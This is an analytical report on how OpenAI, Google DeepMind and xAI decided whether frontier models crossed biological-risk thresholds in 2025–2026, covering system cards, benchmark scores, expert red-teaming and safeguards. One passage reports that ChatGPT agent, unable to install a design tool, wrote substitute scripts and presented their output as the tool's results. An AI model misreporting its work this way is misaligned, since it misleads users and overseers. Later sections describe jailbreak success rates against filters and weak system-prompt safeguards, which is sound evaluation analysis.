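ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products, deep research, which carries out long searches and writes reports, and Operator, which controls a web browser. It could also run code and read a user's email and files. OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, conceding in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was OpenAI's first High designation in biology.

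A reader would not have inferred the move to High from the scores alone. The table compares the agent with the human baselines. It also includes o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that OpenAI assessed in August.

| Test | Human baseline | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | average 40%; in August's harder format, median expert 22.1% | above | above, but no higher than earlier models | above |
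| Open-ended protocol questions | median expert 42%, consensus 54% | 43% at best, later revised to below 42% | below 42%, but the highest of the three | below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | between the two, and the highest of the three | between the two | between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench, new in August | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | one point below gpt-5-thinking | no figure | one point above o3 |

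The agent improved on earlier models only on the protocol questions, where it still did worse than the median expert. OpenAI also lowered o3's April score on this test. Models that browse the web can sometimes find an answer online instead of working it out, and after OpenAI removed more of these cases, o3 no longer beat the median expert. So by July the published evidence that o3 was dangerous had weakened slightly, yet OpenAI took a more cautious view of a similar model.

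The amount of outside testing did change. Eight people from SecureBio tried a helpful-only version of the agent and found it roughly as capable as o3, except on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. They gave it 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that o3 always got right. The agent failed the hard questions and answered the easy ones correctly. It did worse than o3 on two similar tests, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long search.

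The agent's clearest advantage was on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of knowledge that few scientists have. SecureBio chose ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 typically got wrong. The agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent were no better than o3, it would still get 4 or more right about one time in twenty. This is decent evidence that the agent improved on o3, but only for questions that SecureBio picked because searching should help.

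The longer tasks gave mixed results. The agent nearly always got a perfect score on a routine DNA design task and partly completed a task about obtaining a pathogen, where it avoided a mistake that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Two virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours found that it could do background reading, design experiments and give practical help in one conversation. They thought this made the path to harm clearer than it had been with earlier models.

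OpenAI also paid more attention to the people its threshold describes. It asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model and estimate how much it would help different users. They rated the model about as good as a specialist on questions of knowledge and protocol, but it did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields with laboratory experience the most. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

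The novice in OpenAI's threshold resembles the undergraduate more than the graduate student. In effect, the experts thought that the agent could help people somewhat above the threshold's level, but were less sure that it could help people at that level. Their assessment doesn't show that the agent had reached High, but would be hard to use to show that it hadn't.

### The argument from small increments

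OpenAI justified the designation by saying that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and the agent was a little better. Each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across" the threshold.

An example shows the problem this argument addresses. Suppose a model at the threshold would score 70 on a test that can't reliably detect differences of less than 5 points. A company releases four models in a row, scoring 62, 65, 68 and 71. Each is too close to the one before for the test to tell them apart. If the company clears every model that isn't clearly more capable than the last one it cleared, it will clear all four, including the one above the threshold.

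A company can avoid this by measuring progress from a fixed point, as Anthropic did by comparing each new model with the last one it had fully tested. OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to compare a model only with its predecessor, but it isn't enough to determine which model a company should act on. In the example, it applies equally to the models that score 65 and 71.

The argument supports OpenAI's decision only if a company should apply the safeguards when it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not made this its written default. OpenAI's framework lists what the Safety Advisory Group's next steps "can include", and treating a model as High without finding that it is High isn't on the list. The framework doesn't forbid this, but OpenAI had no published rule for when to do it.

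In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) explained the designation as meaning that the model can give novices meaningful assistance, a finding OpenAI had declined to make. Nolan also quoted a more careful statement by Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Barak wrote that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

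### GPT-5 in August

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) designates gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, as High. The company again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but its reason for the designation was different from July's. It treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates, which might be more capable.

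This time SecureBio could run its full question sets ten times each, and it found little difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3:

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | no figure |

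Longer tasks with the helpful-only versions gave similar results. On a virology design task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. On a laboratory automation task, o3 matched the human baseline of 0.22, while gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15. SecureBio's experts also questioned the two models by hand and found them broadly similar.

These results also cast doubt on the usual assumption that a helpful-only version shows the most a model can do. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, almost 11 points lower than the ordinary version. The helpful-only version of o3 scored about 12 points lower than its ordinary version. The ordinary versions rarely refused these questions, so refusals barely lowered their scores. The training that removes refusals may also remove some ability, or the versions may have differed in other ways. Either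 way, a company that tests only the helpful-only version could underestimate its model.

### Whether the same reasoning would have covered o3

Most of OpenAI's July argument would have applied to o3 in April. OpenAI had already written in the o3 card that its models were on the cusp of High and that it expected rapid progress to continue. It had made the same remark about deep research in February. The only doubt is whether o3 improved on a model already at the cusp, because deep research ran on an early version of o3.

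The best case for treating the two models differently is that ChatGPT agent could do things that o3 couldn't. A novice's main difficulty may be not knowing what to ask or which sources to trust, and a system that can search, read and combine obscure papers helps with that more than one that only answers questions well. Standard question sets would partly miss this advantage because OpenAI tries to filter out answers that a model has looked up. This is sensible for testing reasoning, but looked-up answers are just as useful to a novice. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to work across many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. If that is right, the agent was a larger step than its scores indicate.

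But OpenAI had been selling much of that ability since February. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a product that already carried out multi-step research on the internet, read files and ran code to analyse data. SecureBio compared the agent mostly with o3, so its results don't show how much the agent improved on deep research. The agent was clearly new in combining research with a browser that could act on websites, but OpenAI's seven experts thought it was weaker at acting.

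The other explanation is that OpenAI changed how much proof it required. It lacked definitive evidence that either o3 or the agent could help novices, yet it placed o3 below High in April and treated the agent as High in July. The best evidence for this explanation is OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as High. If the agent's new abilities had been decisive, GPT-5 should have stayed below the threshold, because SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. OpenAI's stated reason was readiness for future updates rather than anything gpt-5-thinking could do, and that would have been an equally good reason to treat o3 as High in April.

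ChatGPT agent's High rating in July probably reflected some new abilities as well as a changed standard, but the changed standard seems to explain almost all of GPT-5's High rating in August.

The new standard was arguably the better one. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran's article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks), praises OpenAI for classifying the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommends that other developers do the same. Her reservations are about the safeguards: how well they would resist attempts to get around them, how OpenAI would vet researchers for fuller access, and how quickly it would catch someone with bad intentions. Teran does not discuss o3, but the April decision would not meet the standard she recommends.

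OpenAI did not apply the new standard to its earlier models. In the July card, it still labels o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology", and in August o3 was still in use alongside its successor gpt-5-thinking, which SecureBio couldn't clearly distinguish from it in biology. The practical difference may have been small, since o3 already had early versions of the safeguards. But the labels for o3 and gpt-5-thinking can't both be informative about ability. Taken at face value, they imply that OpenAI's models became notably more dangerous over the summer, and SecureBio's results for gpt-5-thinking give little support for that.

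Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made much the same kind of decision as Anthropic had about that model, on evidence only slightly more worrying than it had on o3. This suggests that the companies' split in May had more to do with the burden of proof than with any difference between o3 and Opus 4.

### Biological designations after GPT-5

The designations of 2025 also made later ones less important. Under the April 2025 framework, a new release needs assessment if it might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. OpenAI wrote such a report for ChatGPT agent, so whether a later model with the same protections has reached High makes little difference to what the company must do. In biology, it matters more whether a model has reached Critical, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI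 had looked for signs of this in ChatGPT agent, and the outside experts it hired rated none of their conversations with the model as Critical.

In an August 2026 post about cyber capabilities, OpenAI was still cautious about High, recalling June 2025 as the time when its models "approached the high capability threshold for biology". The following month, *Safety overview* (2026) was more definite about cyber capability, describing OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as meeting the Critical threshold. A developer can test a claim about cyber capability by letting a model attack computer systems built for the purpose. The nearest equivalent in biology is a laboratory study in which novices attempt harmless substitute tasks, and in June 2025 OpenAI said it was investing in such studies.

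## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think: alerts without a final finding

Google DeepMind made a similar decision about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. It reported an alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1 and added safeguards, but left open whether the model had reached that level. It answered in November, in half a sentence, without giving the supporting analysis.

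### How the two-step procedure works

Google DeepMind treats an alert as a warning, separate from a finding that a model has reached a critical capability level. An alert commits the company only to assessing how close the model is to that level and writing a response plan for an internal council to approve. The plan can go as far as withholding the model's release until there are adequate safeguards. The company's February 2025 framework sets no deadline for the assessment or the plan and does not promise to publish the result.

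An alert may be only a forecast about the next round of tests, as it was for Deep Think's cyber capability, where Google DeepMind was confident that the model had not reached the level. Or it may mean that the company can't tell whether the model has already reached the level, as it did for Deep Think's CBRN capability.

Anthropic and OpenAI had no such status in their 2025 policies. Anthropic defaulted to the higher level in uncertain cases, and OpenAI used deep dives as a step towards a finding, not as a label for a model already on sale. Google DeepMind could release a model while the second step was under way and accurately describe it as neither above nor below the level.

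Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN and may have reached the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* misreported this, saying that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and may have reached the alert threshold for CBRN.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Deep Think builds on, in late March 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes Deep Think as the first model to reach the alert threshold for the CBRN level, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither the threshold nor the level. This matches OpenAI's finding on o3, a model of similar general ability.

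At release, the public had no safety findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google still hadn't published a model card, which a spokesperson said was "forthcoming". In July 2023, Google had pledged at the White House to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including its tests for dangerous capabilities. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of the passages the article quotes sets a deadline, so Google could argue that it was late rather than in breach.

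The spokesperson also said that Google had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind uses these terms for checks of general behaviour, such as whether the model produces hate speech or content that endangers children. It describes its frontier safety tests, which cover dangerous capabilities, separately. Google may well have run those tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't show that it did.

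In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google DeepMind postponed the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series became generally available. People were therefore using the model for weeks before they could read the full evidence on it. Nolan and Kahn point out that OpenAI had similarly published the system card for deep research weeks after the product. A late card doesn't make a determination wrong, but nobody outside the company can question the determination when it matters most.

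### The evidence on Deep Think

The Deep Think card came out on the day of the release. Google DeepMind based its CBRN assessment on four kinds of evidence.

The multiple-choice questions came from three outside sources: the early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and a set of biology and chemistry questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Staff ran each set 100 times with the answer options shuffled to reduce the effects of chance and option order. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every set.

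Open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They ranged from what a layperson might ask to what would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Specialists judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and usefulness to an attacker. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models and was sometimes more accurate. A few answers were precise and realistic enough that someone might act on them, but the model did not consistently help with all the key steps. The company had no open-ended questions on chemical topics and relied on outside testers for those.

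Google DeepMind's **expert red-teaming** involved 8 people from inside the company and 7 from outside. They worked through scenarios chosen because earlier results had looked worrying, and considered everything an attacker with few resources would need. The company then asked them how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

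Independent groups, which the card doesn't name, were still testing Deep Think with their own methods. They had previously found that Gemini models could give high-level strategies but not the complete, error-free protocols that an attacker with few resources would need. In their interim view, Deep Think planned better and sometimes gave usable technical detail, but still made mistakes that only an expert would notice, which matter more to a novice than to a specialist.

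Google DeepMind wrote that the red-teaming and the model's general capabilities were the "primary drivers" of the alert. The alert therefore came mainly from the judgement of fifteen people, not from a score crossing a threshold. Deloitte's red-teamers had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.

When a model helps with only some steps of an attack, its effect on the overall risk is hard to estimate. Suppose an attack has three steps and a novice has a one in ten chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all three is one in a thousand. If a model raises the chance to one in two for two of the steps, the overall chance becomes one in forty, which is 25 times higher. But if the novice can't do the third step at all, the same help makes no difference. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and the experts' disagreement about it is a good reason to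 call for more study.

Outsiders can't repeat this reasoning for Deep Think. Google DeepMind reasonably withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse, but it also did not publish the experts' estimates, even as a range, or the result that would have counted as an alert. Anthropic had published the bounds for its planning trial but did not explain them.

### Whether the alert was a precautionary designation

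The three companies used similar language in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI's meant something different. Anthropic, looking back on its decision about Opus 4, wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic training. Google DeepMind wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the level. Both companies were admitting that they could not show their model was safe. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" about ChatGPT agent, meaning that it had not shown the model was dangerous. Developers also lack such evidence about models that nobody worries about, so OpenAI needed its argument from small increments as well.

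The safeguards on Deep Think also went well beyond what an alert required. The February 2025 framework requires the full process only for models that have reached a critical capability level: safeguards, a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are enough), and a review of that case before general release. Google DeepMind put Deep Think through this process anyway. It trained and filtered the model to withhold dangerous help, limited how much people could use it, and had its Responsibility and Safety Council review the safety case before launch. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, who could have accounts disabled. These checks ran after the model had answered, on the theory that building a weapon takes many conversations, which leaves time to notice misuse. The company's protection against model theft already met the standard for a model at the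 critical capability level.

The Deep Think decision was in effect a precautionary designation. It had a firmer basis in written policy than OpenAI's July designation, because Google states in its framework that it expects most response plans to centre on safeguards.

But an alert in general is weaker than a precautionary designation in several ways:

- **The safeguards are discretionary.** Google DeepMind could have answered the alert with more testing if it had judged Deep Think to be far from the level. Anthropic had no such option for a model that it couldn't clear. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on a later version, makes a related point: the earlier frameworks tied their requirements mainly to the critical levels.
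- **The safety case was internal.** Anthropic published a redacted version of its own argument, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), so that outsiders could at least see its structure. Google DeepMind summarised its safeguards in about two pages.
- **The status can lapse quietly.** No rule required the company to announce how the second step ended, or to explain why a later and stronger model did not set off the same alert.

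The last weakness turned out to matter, because Google DeepMind's next flagship model did not set off the alert.

### The answer in November

Google DeepMind published its final finding on Deep Think in the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), "but our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not publish the promised assessment itself, so readers don't learn what new tests staff ran, whether the fifteen experts changed their minds, or what the outside testers finally concluded.

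It is unclear which version of the threshold the analysis used. The company had updated its framework in September, and the new wording covered attackers with medium resources and also required "additional expected harm at severe scale". The report discusses the updated framework only after giving the finding on Deep Think, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the finding used the old wording.

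Still, Google DeepMind did resolve the question with a brief answer, which is better than leaving it open, as Anthropic apparently did for Opus 4. The answer may well be right, since the outside testers' interim results had supported the same conclusion.

In the same report, the company said that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. This new status is effectively a precautionary designation, and it separates the two meanings that an alert had combined in August. But it does not appear in the next version of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). That version's rules for accepting a risk cover models that the company's assessment indicates have reached a level and models that it indicates have not, but they don't mention models for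 which the assessment is inconclusive.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the alert threshold

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold for CBRN, although Deep Think had. The multiple-choice tests don't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, with a notable improvement over Deep Think in the cloning section, and about the same on virology.

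The difference was in the expert judgements. Red-teamers had found that Deep Think gave substantial uplift in some parts of the process, but they found that Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers with low to medium resources only "minimal uplift", mostly by saving them time. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, they found, but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers agreed that the model might save trained people time, but found that it helped people with less training little and sometimes made things worse.

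One of three possible explanations is that Deep Think's method of pursuing many lines of thought at once made it more useful than Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode. The next release makes this unlikely to be the main reason. In February 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in its own Deep Think mode and again found it below the CBRN alert threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger than the 2025 Deep Think, which had set off the alert. Even without Deep Think mode, it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 34.8% for the 2025 model.

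Another explanation is that the tests improved. For Gemini 3 Pro, the red-teamers had a written summary of what an attacker could find on the internet at each stage, which makes it harder to credit a model for repeating public information. Google DeepMind also had early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Such a trial is much closer to the real threat than a questionnaire. But the company gave no figures from it, and a result for Gemini 2.5 Pro can't show that a more capable model is below the threshold.

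The remaining explanation is that the alert threshold moved, which Google DeepMind largely confirms. It described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and no longer focused mainly on capability in isolation. Including attackers with medium resources should make the threshold easier to reach. Requiring additional expected harm probably makes it harder to reach, because a model can give good technical help and remain below the threshold if staff think few attackers would succeed with that help. The company calls its estimates of such harm "highly uncertain".

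Changing the test was defensible because the new one measures what the policy is meant to prevent, and an alert that triggers for models well below the level is of little use. But Google DeepMind did not publish Deep Think's result under the new rule or Gemini 3 Pro's under the old one, either of which would have shown how much of the change came from the rule. Google DeepMind seems to have become less cautious in the autumn, at least in its labels, after OpenAI had become more cautious over the summer about models of similar ability. The practical effect may have been small, because Google DeepMind kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a precaution.

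The April 2026 framework (Version 3.1) makes such changes easier. The 2025 policy mentioned adjusting the alert threshold only if fast progress made the safety buffer (the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level) too small. Under Version 3.1, a response plan may also include "updating the alert threshold" when the model that triggered it remains far from the critical level. Google DeepMind can therefore respond to an alert by changing the threshold, and outsiders would have trouble noticing a change to the CBRN threshold because the company doesn't publish it.

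The findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro were even harder to check. Google DeepMind gave one short paragraph on CBRN and referred readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro report for details. It had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable". It called Gemini 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable", but still lacking novelty and complete instructions for critical stages. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had run its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary.

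### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is far longer than the 20-page card for Deep Think. It assesses Argon against the critical level for CBRN and against a lower "tracked" level, which the April framework introduced for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

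Argon ended the run of CBRN findings below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind wrote in its report's summary that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information, as quoted in Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company also reported a significant increase in capability and new safeguards in response.

| Model | Finding on CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Wording of the level |
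|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | below the alert threshold | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | alert; could not rule out the level, then "not met" in November | February 2025, probably also for the November finding |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | below the alert threshold | updated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | below the alert threshold | updated |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | cannot rule out "approaching" the level, for biology | updated |

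Read literally, the wording for Argon is weaker than the wording for Deep Think. In August 2025, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the level, while in October 2026 it could not rule out that Argon was approaching it, which would be true even of a model some way short of the level. Google DeepMind may not have intended the difference, and Mowshowitz reads the findings as a failure to rule out various thresholds. He also found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

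Mowshowitz praised the length of the report, 217 pages by his count, but often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

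## Grok 4 and open-weight models: strong models without an equivalent designation

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each given a leading model extra biological safeguards without finding that it had reached a threshold. xAI's Grok 4, a model of similar general ability, got no equivalent designation because xAI's policy limited what its product could answer and did not classify the model itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released that month, got none because OpenAI tested it and found it below its High threshold. The leading open-weight models from China got none because the main Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, had no published policy under which to make a finding.

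### Grok 4's biology results

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 17 July, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but had published no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after people could start using the model.

xAI removed the safeguards before it measured Grok 4's knowledge of biology. The version it sells to businesses scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), nearly three times the expert average. It scored 47% on BioLP-bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where experts average 38.4%. xAI called this "superhuman" and named biology as its area of highest concern. It also wrote, citing outside research, that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making biological weapons, which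 is close to what its rivals' thresholds describe. By November, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the wording was that such models "may" do so.

The November card also has results for Grok 4 on three parts of LAB-Bench, and they are much less alarming. The table combines them with later results from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Test, without safeguards | Human baseline | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
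|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 60%, later given as 55% | 61% | 54% |
| BioLP-bench | 38% | 47% | 37% | no figure |
| WMDP, biology questions (weapons-related knowledge) | 61% | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| LAB-Bench, repairing protocols | 79% | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| LAB-Bench, reading figures | 77% | 29% | 34% | 66% |
| LAB-Bench, cloning problems | 60% | 45% | 46% | 67% |

Grok 4 beat the experts on the tests closest to weapons work but did worse than people on ordinary laboratory reasoning. Its VCT score probably overstates its ability, because xAI used only the questions without images, while the expert average comes from a test that includes them. Grok 4's 60% therefore doesn't show that it was better at virology than o3, which scored about 42% in SecureBio's own runs. xAI's later cards also give two different scores for the same model, 60% and 55%, without explanation. The tests changed between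 cards, and xAI did not always update the text to match. In April 2026 it still wrote that its model was worse than humans at cloning problems, although its table shows the model ahead.

All of these tests are sets of questions. The August card has no trial with novices and no interviews by biosecurity experts, which were the most informative evidence on Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, which it considered low because governments control the relevant information and materials.

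### A limit on answers

xAI concluded that Grok 4 was low-risk "with these mitigations", meaning its refusals and filters. That is a judgement about the product. Its rivals' thresholds concern the model underneath, and xAI's policy had no equivalent.

An earlier draft, from February 2025, had come closer (xAI, 2025). It listed public tests with example limits of 15% on the VCT, 20% on BioLP-bench, 50% on the LAB-Bench protocol questions and 65% on the WMDP biology questions. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if the model's scores stayed within such limits. Grok 4 without safeguards exceeded all four by a wide margin. xAI did not necessarily break a promise, because the numbers were placeholders and the draft was for models not yet in development. xAI probably also meant to test models with their safeguards on, since the best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4% on the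 VCT and a 15% limit on raw ability would have ruled out every leading model.

xAI had planned to update the draft within three months, but took six. In the final version, published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, xAI (2025) replaced the example limits on biology tests with a single rule. It built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, and the deployed system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

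A very capable model can pass this test easily. Suppose the set contains 100 restricted questions:

- **A strong model** could answer 90 of them correctly. Its filter and its training to refuse stop 97, so it answers 3. It passes.
- **A weak model** could answer only 10 correctly. It refuses 90 questions, answers the other 10 and gets 1 of those right. Its answer rate is 10%, so it fails.

The weak model fails although it could hardly help anyone. If the developer trains a successor that could answer 99 questions correctly and keeps the same filter, the successor also scores 3%. The test therefore doesn't detect the increase in ability or show that the developer needs better safeguards. Someone who steals the strong model and trains it to stop refusing gets 90 correct answers.

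A limit of 1 in 20 is also fairly weak protection against people who keep trying. If each rewording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban an account that keeps asking, but the rule doesn't account for repeated attempts.

An advantage of the rule, though, is that it applies to every model xAI deploys, so the company can't avoid it by arguing that a borderline model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2026 practice of protecting new models by default has the same advantage, but Anthropic also assesses each model against a higher threshold, whereas xAI's 2025 policy had no second level.

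### Whether Grok 4 passed

xAI did not publish Grok 4's result on its own rule, as the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. The model card has results from a different and broader set of harmful requests, including fraud and violent crime. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Three months later, xAI disclosed that an error in its settings had limited these tests to English. When it ran the full set in six languages on Grok 4.1, the model answered 7% of harmful requests in its reasoning mode and 5% without reasoning.

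The November card was more informative about biology. The new input filter on Grok 4.1, which blocks requests before the model answers, missed 3% of restricted biology questions. It missed 20% when testers added instructions designed to mislead it. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%.

Grok 4.1 therefore meets a limit of 1 in 20 on plain questions but may exceed it under attack. The framework doesn't specify which case counts, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already criticised this ambiguity in the August version. The filter's miss rate is also only an upper bound on how often users get answers, because the model may refuse questions that the filter lets through. xAI's rule applies to the combined figure, which the company did not publish. When xAI (2025) revised the framework at the end of December to comply with a new California law, it kept the limit but still didn't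 specify which case counts.

### The safeguards xAI did add

Grok 4 had safeguards even though it had no designation. xAI wrote that it had deployed filters for biological weapons "due to Grok 4's strong dual-use biological capabilities", and similar ones for chemical weapons. The filters cover steps in making a weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, that xAI identified with SecureBio and other outside experts. High test scores had thus led to extra safeguards, much as they had at Google DeepMind. This was in effect a precautionary designation, though xAI did not call it one and had no written rule for when to make one.

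*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups the four companies together because, in its account, all of them acknowledge that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities and rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. It ranks them by the evidence they published about those safeguards. It finds that Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind published almost no information and xAI didn't explain what its "filters" were or how well they worked. In November, xAI partly answered this criticism by publishing its filter's error rates.

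It is less clear what safeguards Grok 4 had at launch, because the card describes the product as of 20 August. According to the critique of xAI's framework, it was apparently only in late August that the company added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. xAI relied heavily on such instructions and reported that they greatly reduced harmful answers. They are a fragile safeguard if a business customer can write its own system prompt. In April 2026, xAI's automated audit found that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

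A designation would have added little protection to a model that already had good filters. It would mainly have helped outsiders know what xAI believed about the model and which safeguards the company had to keep. In 2025 the answer-rate rule partly served this purpose, because it set a public limit that xAI had to stay under. The company dropped the rule the following summer.

### xAI's new policy and findings in 2026

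xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June 2026, with much of its vocabulary taken from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The published text no longer has a 1-in-20 rule or any other numerical limit. xAI commits to releasing a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and decides this by reviewing "risk tiers" that it mentions but doesn't set out. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is close to OpenAI's wording.

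Other parts of xAI's policy are stronger than before. The company now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its security goal must account for insiders and state-backed attackers, whereas its 2025 policy aimed only to stop motivated non-state attackers.

xAI's model cards then began to report findings that look like its rivals' threshold determinations. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) describes the model's weapons-related knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) places that model "below the FAIF safety thresholds", referring to the new framework. The framework doesn't define these thresholds, so readers can't tell what level of capability either model fell below.

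The scores don't explain the finding. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on the VCT, above the 60% that xAI had called superhuman a year earlier. It also got 79.6% on open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's median expert scored 42% on a similar set, though the questions and grading may differ. xAI may have good reasons for setting its threshold above these results, such as evidence that knowledge alone doesn't help people much, but it has not published them. Its stated reason is that the model gives "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", which doesn't settle how much the model would help a novice, the question its rivals ask.

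The evidence on Grok 4.6's safeguards is better. With safeguards on, the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry question in xAI's internal sets. It also refused 90.7% of a separate set of the most sensitive research questions, which are not malicious but could contribute to a weapon, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. It complied with 0.04% of requests in the company's standard set of jailbreaks, but on another public set its compliance rate rose to 3.9%, from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

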